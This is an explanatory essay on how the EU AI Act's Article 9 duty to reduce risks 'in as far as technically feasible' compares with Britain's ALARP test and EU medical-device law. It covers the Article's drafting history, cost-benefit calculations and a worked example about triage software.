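# "As far as technically feasible": the EU AI Act's risk-reduction standard compared with ALARP

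## What Article 9 requires of providers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, and places few duties or none on most everyday systems. High-risk systems fall between these extremes. Companies may sell them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

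An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the article's current wording. The first way covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if that product needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating people's credit. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

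Most of the duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer screening applicants.

Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. Article 9(5)(a) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". Safety law in Britain and elsewhere often uses a different limit, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets a company stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. How far the two standards differ depends first on the rest of Article 9.

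### The procedure

Article 9 mostly does not name who must meet its requirements. For example, a risk management system "shall be established, implemented, documented and maintained". Article 16(a) obliges providers to ensure that their systems comply with all the high-risk requirements, including Article 9 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 16*).

The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, so a provider can lower a risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. The Act covers harms to health, safety or fundamental rights, which include discrimination and loss of privacy as well as physical injury. Article 9 also uses the word "hazard", which the Act does not define. A related law, the General Product Safety Regulation, ties risk to the probability of "a hazard causing harm" (quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*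 entry), so a hazard is the source of a possible harm. In a CV-sorting tool, the hazard might be training data from years in which a firm hired mostly men. The harm is the rejection of a qualified woman, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how much it harms her.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 2 describes "a continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's whole life, with these steps:

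1. The provider identifies and analyses "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. It evaluates further risks that come to light in data from the system's use after sale.
4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks from step 1.

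The intended purpose is whatever use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider can therefore limit its risk analysis somewhat by specifying a narrower purpose, which brings fewer risks in intended use. The misuse clause restricts how far this can go. Misuse is foreseeable if it may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if a hiring tool's instructions tell recruiters to read every application, but busy recruiters will predictably reject everyone the tool ranks low without reading their applications, the provider has to evaluate that risk too.

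The drafting is slightly inconsistent. Step 4 covers only the risks from step 1, which concern intended use, but Article 9(5)(a), which contains the feasibility wording, refers to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" and so seems to include misuse and later discoveries as well. The Act's preamble supports the wider scope, though a preamble only explains a law and does not create duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, the provider should implement mitigation measures in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The same recital makes an exception for additional training, which is one of the most obvious design measures for a machine-learning system. Dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", although the recital encourages providers to consider such training where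 necessary and appropriate.

Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to find the most suitable measures and to confirm that it performs consistently and meets the other high-risk requirements. Tests may take place at any point in development, but the system must be tested before it goes on the market. Tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are fixed beforehand and suited to the intended purpose. Article 9 does not set these thresholds. For the CV tool, the provider might decide before testing that the wrongful rejection rates for men and women may not differ by more than a stated margin. If the difference is larger, the provider changes the design or adds safeguards and tests again. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

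### Acceptable risk and the order of measures

Paragraph 5 contains two tests, which summaries of the Act often run together.

One is a test of result, which requires measures that leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define residual risk, but *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2024) gives the usual meaning, which is the risk that remains once risk controls are in place. The test applies both to the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and to "the overall residual risk" of the system. Testing the overall risk matters because small risks add up. Ten independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, together give a chance of about 1 in 100. A provider could reasonably accept each of the ten and still find the total too high.

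Article 9 does not set a level at which risk becomes acceptable or specify who decides whether it is. In practice the provider decides first, because it runs the risk management system. Under Recital 65, it should "document and explain the choices made" and involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. An assessment body or a public authority may later disagree with the provider's decision.

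The other test concerns the choice of measures. When a provider identifies the most appropriate ones, it must ensure three things:

| Step in Article 9(5) | What the provider must ensure | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design | "elimination or reduction" of risks "through adequate design and development" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| (b) Mitigation and control | "adequate mitigation and control measures addressing risks that cannot be eliminated" | "where appropriate" |
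| (c) Information and training | the information for deployers that Article 13 requires, and training | "where appropriate", for the training only |

Point (b) implies the order, although the text never states it explicitly. The point deals with risks that "cannot be eliminated", which presupposes that the provider has already tried to design them out. A provider therefore cannot use a warning in the manual in place of a safer design that it could have built.

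"Technically feasible" applies only to the design step. The full phrase is "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and the common paraphrase, that providers must reduce risk as far as technically feasible, omits the second half. Suppose the maker of the CV tool could cut wrongful rejections further by requiring two recruiters to review every decision. That is technically possible, but it controls how people use the tool rather than changing the tool itself, so it probably falls under point (b), where the provider has to ask whether the measure is appropriate and adequate. Some measures are harder to classify. For example, a screen that prevents recruiters from recording a rejection until they have opened the application is both a design feature and a control on use.

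Because the tests are separate, a system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a CV-screening tool might wrongly reject 2 in every 100 qualified applicants. The provider judges this acceptable because recruiters reread all rejections and catch most of the mistakes. A known retraining method would reduce this to 1 in 100, but the provider has not used it. The residual risk may well be acceptable, but on the plain wording of Article 9 the design step is incomplete because a technically feasible reduction is still available.

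In the reverse case, a provider has tried every available design technique, but its tool still rejects qualified disabled applicants three times as often as others. Point (a) requires no further design changes, but the residual risk may still be unacceptable. If it is, the provider would have to add effective controls, narrow the intended purpose, or keep the tool off the market. Showing that it did all it could would not be enough, because the requirement that residual risk be acceptable has no feasibility limit.

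The end of paragraph 5 requires providers, when reducing risks from use, to give due consideration to the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, and to the likely setting. For example, a safeguard that depends on a statistician reading a dashboard does little in an office that has no statistician.

### The surrounding qualifiers

Several other phrases in and around Article 9 are relevant to how much a provider must do, but lawyers disagree about how they affect the design duty.

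Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. It determines which risks the article covers before the question of how far to reduce them arises. It includes the word "reasonably", which the design clause in Article 9(5)(a) does not.

Article 9(4) requires risk management measures to take account of the combined effects of the high-risk requirements, including how they interact. The aim is to reduce risks more effectively while still striking "an appropriate balance" when the provider implements the requirements. For example, a change that makes a system harder to attack might make its decisions harder to explain. The balance is between measures, and Article 9(4) does not mention balancing safety against expense.

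Article 9(2)(d), step 4 in the list above, requires measures that are "appropriate and targeted". Both terms describe how well a measure fits a risk, and the Act defines neither. Under Article 8(1), providers must meet all the high-risk requirements, taking into account the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Recital 65 also ties the choice of risk measures to the state of the art in AI. Neither Article 8(1) nor Recital 65 states whether a technique that works only in a research laboratory counts as technically feasible.

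Article 9 never uses the words "cost" or "benefit", and it sets no ratio between a system's benefits and its risks. Article 7, however, requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, among other criteria, when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Some provisions also take the size of a business into account. Article 17, for example, lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, provided that it keeps the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires.

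### When the duty applies, and the fines

No provider is legally required to follow Article 9 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Union therefore postponed the rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

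The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9(5). Its list of amendments skips from Article 6 to Article 10, and the consolidated text of Article 9 has no amendment mark.

The Omnibus did change where Article 9 applies. It removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that remain, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where Articles 9 to 15 may apply in a limited form because the product's own law protects people at least as well. Article 9(10) already allows a provider with risk management duties under another EU law to combine the two procedures, and the Commission must publish guidelines on doing so by 1 August 2027.

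Under Article 99 of the Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the next size up, which the Act calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €60 million for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €300,000 for a small one with a turnover of €10 million. Authorities setting a fine consider the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected, the size of the company and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. They may also consider "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" through the breach, which could include the money a provider saved by leaving out a safety measure.

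## Where the wording came from

The design clause in Article 9 of the AI Act is adapted from medical-device law. For decades, EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, have required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP). The European Commission accepts that cost limits what this standard requires of machinery manufacturers, but it objected when a technical standard for medical devices let manufacturers take cost into account.

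### Laws and standards

Most EU product-safety laws follow a model called the New Approach, which dates from a Council resolution of 7 May 1985. The recitals of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation describe how it works. The law contains only "essential requirements", the safety results a product must achieve. Standards bodies such as CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, then write the technical details at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists one of these harmonised standards, authorities presume that products following it meet the requirements it covers. For example, the law requires manufacturers to prevent accidents from contact with moving parts, and a standard might specify how far a guard must be from a blade.

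Manufacturers do not have to follow the standards. They can use another solution if they show in their technical file that it meets the essential requirements. But the European Commission, in its guide to machinery law, expects any alternative to be at least as safe as the standard's solution.

A harmonised standard cannot lower the level of safety the law requires. If the Commission or a national government thinks a standard falls short of that level, it can raise a formal objection, and the standard may lose some or all of its presumption of conformity. The Commission used this procedure in the dispute over medical devices.

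### Machinery law and the cost of safety

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, requires manufacturers to apply three principles "in the order given":

1. "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", through inherently safe design and construction;
2. "take the necessary protective measures in relation to risks that cannot be eliminated";
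3. inform users of the risks that remain, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

A manufacturer might replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with a non-flammable one (step 1), fit a guard over a moving part (step 2) and put a warning in the manual (step 3). According to the Commission's guide, the manufacturer must "exhaust all the possible inherently safe design measures" before turning to guards.

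On its own, step 1 seems to leave no room for cost, but other parts of the directive make it less strict. Under one of the general principles at the start of the same annex, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every requirement in full, the machine must come as close as possible. Recital 14 says that manufacturers should apply the requirements "with discernment", taking account of the state of the art and of "technical and economic requirements".

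The European Commission concludes from this recital that the state of the art depends partly on cost. The manufacturer must use the most effective technical means available at the time "for a cost which is reasonable", given the total cost of that type of machinery and the seriousness of the harm. Cost matters more when the risk is a minor injury from which people fully recover. When the risk is death, the cost "barrier" is "extremely high". A €5,000 sensor for a €100,000 press would therefore probably be compulsory if it prevented amputations, but might not be if it only prevented bruised fingers.

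Manufacturers must keep up with technical progress, so a safety device that was once too expensive can become compulsory when its price falls. They need not use methods that are still at the research stage or not generally available on the market.

So machinery law softens the formula, although only a recital mentions economics. According to the Commission's guide, courts may still use recitals to work out what lawmakers intended.

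On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and changes the first step. In the European Union's consolidated text of May 2026, manufacturers must "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks". The regulation keeps the recital on technical and economic requirements. This matters for AI because the regulation will now contain the requirements for AI in machinery, and Recital 65 of the AI Act mentions the state of the art but not economics.

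### The medical-device dispute

Three directives from the 1990s governed medical devices before the current law, and they too required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. To show compliance, manufacturers used ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. An annex to its 2007 edition described ALARP, which lets manufacturers consider cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* reports that manufacturers typically scored each risk by probability and severity, and did not have to reduce the lowest-scoring risks any further.

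In October 2010, a regular review confirmed the standard by a broad majority. The next month, the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including this one.

The result was a new European edition, CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012*. CEN adopted the 2007 text "without any modification" and dealt with the objection in added annexes, known as Annexes Z. These listed seven "content deviations", where the standard differed from the directives. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) quotes them. According to the third, ALARP "contains an element of economic consideration", whereas the directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and left no room for economic considerations. Manufacturers could therefore no longer rely on ALARP to justify stopping risk reduction because of cost.

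Two other deviations prevented manufacturers from stopping at an acceptable level of risk. Under the second, they could apply their own acceptability criteria only after reducing their risks and weighing them against the device's benefits. Under the fifth, they had to apply every type of control, even if the first type had already made the risk acceptable, unless further controls would not improve safety. Article 9 of the AI Act also separates reducing a risk from judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

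Notified bodies, the organisations that check and certify devices before sale, had to apply the new annexes. In a 2014 paper written with industry associations, they complained that a strict reading left manufacturers unsure "where to stop in reducing risk" and might restrict patients' access to devices by making them less affordable. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group also based a legal argument on a recital in the main devices directive, which called for account to be taken of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". Machinery law has a similar recital, which the Commission used to treat cost as part of the state of the art.

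The paper recommended that manufacturers stop reducing risk when they had met a harmonised standard or, where there was none, another recognised standard. Failing that, they should set and document criteria based on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. They could also stop when further measures would not improve safety, but they must not trade off safety "against business perspectives". The paper did not propose a return to ALARP. Its authors included people from Philips, Siemens and certification bodies, and the Commission did not accept it. It is good evidence of how the strict wording worked in practice, but weaker evidence of what the law meant.

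### The 2017 definition

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), kept the wording. Section 2 of its Annex I added a definition, under which the duty is to reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

The ratio compares what a device does for patients with the harm it may cause them, and does not directly include the manufacturer's costs. Suppose a better sensor would prevent some overdoses from an infusion pump but add €200 to the cost of making the pump. If the pump treats patients just as well, the sensor improves the ratio, and the manufacturer cannot use the definition to justify leaving it out. The definition excuses a manufacturer from changes that would make the device less useful. ISO's 2020 guidance, ISO/TR 24971, gives the example of an electrosurgical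 unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Lowering its power would reduce the risk of injury, but below a certain level the unit no longer works properly.

Section 4 sets out the three steps again, this time "in the following order of priority". Manufacturers must:

- "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture";
- where appropriate, take adequate protection measures against "risks that cannot be eliminated";
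- provide safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The residual risk "associated with each hazard as well as the overall residual risk" must be "judged acceptable". Much of Article 9 follows this annex almost word for word, including the "continuous iterative process" and the consideration of users' knowledge, experience, education and training. Article 9 leaves out the explicit order of priority and the definition in section 2.

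The definition works only for a device with a medical benefit. The Medical Devices Regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses. Annex I replaces the weighing of benefits with a maximum acceptable risk for these products. A January 2022 draft of detailed rules for them, available from the industry association Pharma Deutschland (2022), required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the overall residual risk". Under that wording, a manufacturer could not reject a measure just because it was expensive, but could reject one that reduced a particular risk while making the product more dangerous overall.

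ISO revised its standard in 2019, and CEN's *EN ISO 14971* (2019) replaced the disputed European edition. According to *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the new edition at first had no Annexes Z. A later amendment left its technical content identical to the international text. BSI calls the 2012 differences "perceived" deviations, which suggests that it did not regard all of them as real conflicts with the law.

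ISO's 2020 guidance still discusses cost. In a passage quoted in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, it describes "economic practicability" as the ability to reduce a risk without making a device "too expensive and therefore unavailable". It adds that manufacturers should not use economic practicability to justify unnecessary risks. The guidance is written for manufacturers worldwide and cannot override the EU definition. In European assessments, a manufacturer's use of state-of-the-art measures now serves as evidence that it has reduced risks as far as possible.

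### The drafts of Article 9

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible through adequate design and development", wording that closely followed medical-device law. The proposal did not include the definition in section 2 or mention a benefit-risk ratio, although the definition was already four years old and appeared in the same annex the drafters had followed.

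Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* finds the reason for the omission unclear, but infers that the Commission wanted a narrow reading, in line with its 2010 objection. Another possible explanation is that a risk-benefit ratio designed for patients would not transfer easily to AI systems. A patient usually receives both the benefits and the risks of a medical device, but with a CV-screening tool the employer gets most of the benefit and the applicants bear most of the risk.

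The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both proposed changes to the Commission's draft. The table compares their versions with the final text. A dash means that Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe no change to the draft on that point.

| Point | Commission, April 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known and foreseeable risks | Only risks "most likely to occur" that design or information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | "Reasonably foreseeable risks" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable risks" that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" |
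| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | – | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | Judged "acceptable" | – | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | – | Yes | No |

The Council's main change was to narrow the range of risks that Article 9 covers. Parliament went further in Amendments 261 to 273. Besides the changes in the table, it wanted risk measures to be "appropriate and targeted" and called for "an appropriate and proportionate implementation of the requirements". It limited the evaluation of risks found after sale to "significant" ones. It also wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders in the design step where relevant.

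Parliament put the weighing of benefits in Amendment 273, which changed paragraph 5 of the draft, on testing. The design clause was in paragraph 4, so the amendment would not have directly qualified the words "technically feasible" even if it had stayed in the final text.

The final text combines wording from Parliament and the Council. Parliament's "technically feasible" replaced the Commission's "as far as possible", and the final text also kept Parliament's "appropriate and targeted". The Council's "reasonably mitigated or eliminated" became Article 9(3), but without the restriction to the most likely risks. The final text dropped "reasonably" from the acceptability test, along with Parliament's weighing of benefits. It includes "an appropriate balance" but not Parliament's "proportionate". The involvement of experts and stakeholders moved to the non-binding Recital 65.

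### What the drafts can prove

Lawyers can use earlier drafts of a law to interpret it. This is part of historical interpretation, one of four methods listed in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022). The other three are based on a provision's wording, its place in the whole law and the law's purpose.

The deletions support a strict reading more than any other change does. Parliament had proposed explicit wording on reasonableness and on weighing benefits, so the negotiators knew they could include it. A court might infer that they decided against letting a provider stop reducing risk on those grounds. But negotiators also delete words they consider unnecessary, or trade them for something else. Here they may have thought that "reasonably" in Article 9(3) already covered the point.

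The origin of "technically feasible" is also ambiguous. In Parliament's version the phrase appeared with "reasonably judged to be acceptable", in a set of amendments that mostly made the duties lighter. Parliament may therefore have meant it as a concession to providers, who would not have to attempt what current technology could not do. Without the other phrases it looks stricter, because "technically" refers only to technical limits and not to economic ones. Adding the word seems unlikely to have brought in costs, since the Commission had already excluded them from the broader phrase "as far as possible". However, the negotiators may not have compared the two phrases.

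The medical-device dispute is weaker evidence of intent. It shows how the Commission understood similar words in a different law in 2010. The Commission's guide to machinery law interprets the same formula more generously. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, and the Commission's earlier view did not bind them.

There may also have been little debate about the clause. In December 2022, Schuett knew of no significant public debate about Article 9 and did not expect it to change much, but six months later Parliament voted to replace the words that limit the design duty. The drafts don't show why the three institutions kept "technically feasible" and dropped "reasonably judged". A record of their closed negotiations that explained this would be much better evidence.

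## How ALARP works and where the two standards diverge

ALARP, the standard the Commission objected to in 2010, comes from British workplace law and lets a company weigh its own costs against safety. EU medical-device law doesn't, but it lets the company consider whether a safety measure would make the device less useful. Read literally, the design clause in Article 9 of the AI Act lets a company consider neither cost nor lost usefulness.

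### The British test

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaching this duty is a crime. Risk specialists usually call the test ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

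The definition comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and could leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) also quotes the judgment as saying that the owner must weigh the two as they stood before the accident, so the death itself does not prove that a precaution was worth the sacrifice.

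In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company stops reducing risk when the costs exceed the benefits. Under ALARP, it must continue until the costs of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits, and it has to prove that it has reached that point. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

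UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from Britain's pipeline operators, gives the usual argument for a limit of this kind. A company could spend endlessly trying to eliminate a risk, and economic activity would cease if the law required it. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* (2007), from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, objects that the test makes the legal duty depend on cost as well as on what is physically possible. Its examples include Latimer v AEC, a 1953 case in which an employer did not have to close a factory with an oily floor because the lost production outweighed the risk of a fall.

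Most companies never do the calculation. HSE inspectors first check whether a company follows recognised good practice, and the company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. The calculation matters mainly for serious hazards, complex situations and new technologies that have no established good practice. Many AI systems would probably fall into the last group.

HSE also divides risks into three bands. UKOPA gives the limits as a person's yearly risk of death:

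| Band | Members of the public | Workers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Adopt every reasonably practicable measure |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually, follow good practice |

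Even in the lowest band, companies must take reasonably practicable measures, although they rarely need a detailed analysis. In the highest band, they cannot use cost to justify the risk. Like Article 9, ALARP therefore combines a limit on the remaining risk with a separate duty to reduce it, but the two standards differ in what ends that duty.

### The calculation

The test can be written as a formula. A company must adopt a measure if

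C / B ≤ D

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it would avoid, and D is the disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the same rule in reverse: the company may refuse a measure if C / B is greater than D. HSE warns that there is "no simple formula" for ALARP and treats the result as only one of several considerations.

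To find B, the company multiplies the number of deaths and injuries it expects to prevent by a standard value for each. In 2001 HSE valued a prevented death at about £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 in human costs and £570,000 in financial costs such as lost output. HSE describes the figure as an average cost to society, but recommends it for most cost-benefit analyses of safety measures. UKOPA adjusts the 2001 value for inflation, which gives about £2.5 million, and treats this as a minimum. These values are for small reductions in risk across many people, not for saving a particular person.

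D has no fixed value, and the courts have not settled which factors determine it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, sets D at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more at the border with unacceptable risk. Between these points, inspectors use their judgement. In its general principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE also reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a value of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines.

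The 2004 checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the values then in use, including £1.25 million per death, eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. With D = 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate it.

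The amount is small because the explosion is very unlikely, so the estimate of its probability matters a great deal. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be £820,000. HSE acknowledges that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it expects companies to check whether different assumptions would change the result. The provider of a new AI system would have little accident data on which to base such estimates.

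HSE sets money values for deaths, injuries and ill health, but Article 9 also covers AI harms that HSE does not price, including discrimination and loss of privacy. To apply the formula to a CV-screening tool, someone would have to put a money value on an unfair rejection. HSE accepts comparisons without figures, so ALARP could still work here, but the outcome would depend more on judgement.

### Lost usefulness as a cost

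A safety measure can be cheap to build and still make a product much less useful. HSE's guidance counts this loss only in part.

According to the 2004 checklist, C includes installation, operation, training, maintenance and continuing production losses, such as those from a safety measure that slows down a plant. The company must subtract any savings, and it cannot count costs that fall on other people. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, applies the same rule in its *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016). If a measure slows trains, the train company may count lost revenue and any compensation it pays passengers, but not passengers' inconvenience.

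Lost usefulness can also reduce the benefit, B. If a measure shifts risk onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit, to the extent that the company controls that risk. So ALARP counts lost usefulness if it costs the company money or makes someone less safe, but not if it only leaves users with a worse product.

### Three measures for a triage system

The following example is invented. A company develops software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The main hazard is that the software will mark a seriously ill patient as able to wait. The company values a prevented death at €2 million and uses D = 10, and it is considering three design changes:

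1. **Retraining.** The company retrains the model on better data. This costs €1 million and prevents 1 expected death over the system's life.
2. **Rebuilding.** It rebuilds the system with new data from hundreds of hospitals. This costs €30 million and prevents 0.5 expected deaths.
3. **A lower threshold.** It changes a setting so that the software marks patients as urgent on much weaker evidence. This costs nothing to build and prevents 0.3 expected deaths among patients whom the software would otherwise have missed. But the software now flags nearly everyone, so staff can no longer use it to decide whom to treat first.

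Under ALARP, the company must do the retraining, because it costs only half its €2 million benefit. The company may refuse to rebuild, because rebuilding costs 30 times its €1 million benefit.

The lower threshold has a benefit of €0.6 million and no building cost. On those figures alone, the company would have to adopt it. But hospitals would probably stop buying the software, and if lost sales count like lost production, the company may refuse the change once lost sales exceed €6 million. Oddly, a company with large sales could then refuse a change that one with small sales might have to make. HSE wrote its guidance for workplaces, not products, which may be why the guidance does not address this problem. The company has a better argument if flagging everyone delays treatment for the sickest patients. If the delays cause 0.4 expected deaths, the change causes more deaths than it prevents,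 and B is negative.

Under medical-device law the answers differ, because makers must reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP) without worsening the benefit-risk ratio, whatever it costs them. Retraining and rebuilding both make the software safer without making it less useful, so the company must do both. It doesn't have to lower the threshold, because software that flags nearly everyone has little medical benefit to weigh against its risks.

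On a literal reading of "technically feasible", the company must make all three changes, because each is possible and reduces a known risk through design. The company could object to the lower threshold only by showing that it would not reduce risk overall, for instance because of the deaths from delays.

| | ALARP | Medical-device AFAP | "Technically feasible", read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
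| Retraining | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Rebuilding | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Lower threshold | May refuse if lost sales exceed €6 million or delays cancel the benefit | May refuse | Must adopt, unless it fails to reduce risk |
| Does the maker's cost count? | Yes | No | No |
| Does lost usefulness count? | Only through the maker's losses or added risk to others | Yes | No |

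Whether ALARP requires rebuilding the system depends on the chosen values. At €6 million per prevented death, the ratio would fall to 10 and the company would have to rebuild. Under the two EU standards, the result would be the same at any price.

Most AI systems that sort people have a setting like this threshold, and developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's Annex III list, and much triage software counts as a medical device, so a real company could face both EU duties for the same product.

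### International standards

Companies also manage risk under international standards from ISO and IEC. Some of these take cost into account, but not all of them adopt ALARP.

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation choosing how to deal with a risk weighs the benefits for its objectives against the cost, effort and disadvantages. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. Neither standard requires costs to be grossly disproportionate to benefits before an organisation can reject a measure. Suppose a further change to the triage software would cost €5 million and prevent one death, making the cost 2.5 times the benefit. A company that gave costs and benefits equal weight could refuse the change, but under ALARP with D = 10 it would have to make it.

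ALARP also starts from the interests of the people at risk, whereas ISO 31000 starts from the organisation's own objectives. Organisations using ISO 31000 should also consider their legal obligations and stakeholders' views, so harm to outsiders still counts, but how much it counts depends partly on those objectives.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Cost-effectiveness can influence that level. Once a product reaches the tolerable level, the guide does not require further reductions, whereas ALARP would still require a cheap and effective measure.

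IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when it overheats. An annex that is for information only describes ALARP as one method of deciding what risk is tolerable, so a company can follow IEC 61508 without using ALARP. None of these four documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Cost in EU safety law

EU law itself uses the gross disproportion test in at least one field, the safety of offshore oil and gas operations. Under Article 2(8) of *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a risk is "acceptable" once any further reduction would take time, money or effort "grossly disproportionate" to what it would achieve. The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" appears in recital 14. Yet the directive's objective, stated in recital 2, is to "reduce as far as possible" the occurrence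 of major accidents. Three years earlier, the Commission had interpreted similar words in medical-device law as excluding considerations of cost.

British regulators also let companies weigh cost under a duty that does not mention it. Operators of major chemical sites must "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, under rules that implement another EU directive. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats this duty as equivalent to ALARP. This is a national regulator's interpretation and does not bind EU courts.

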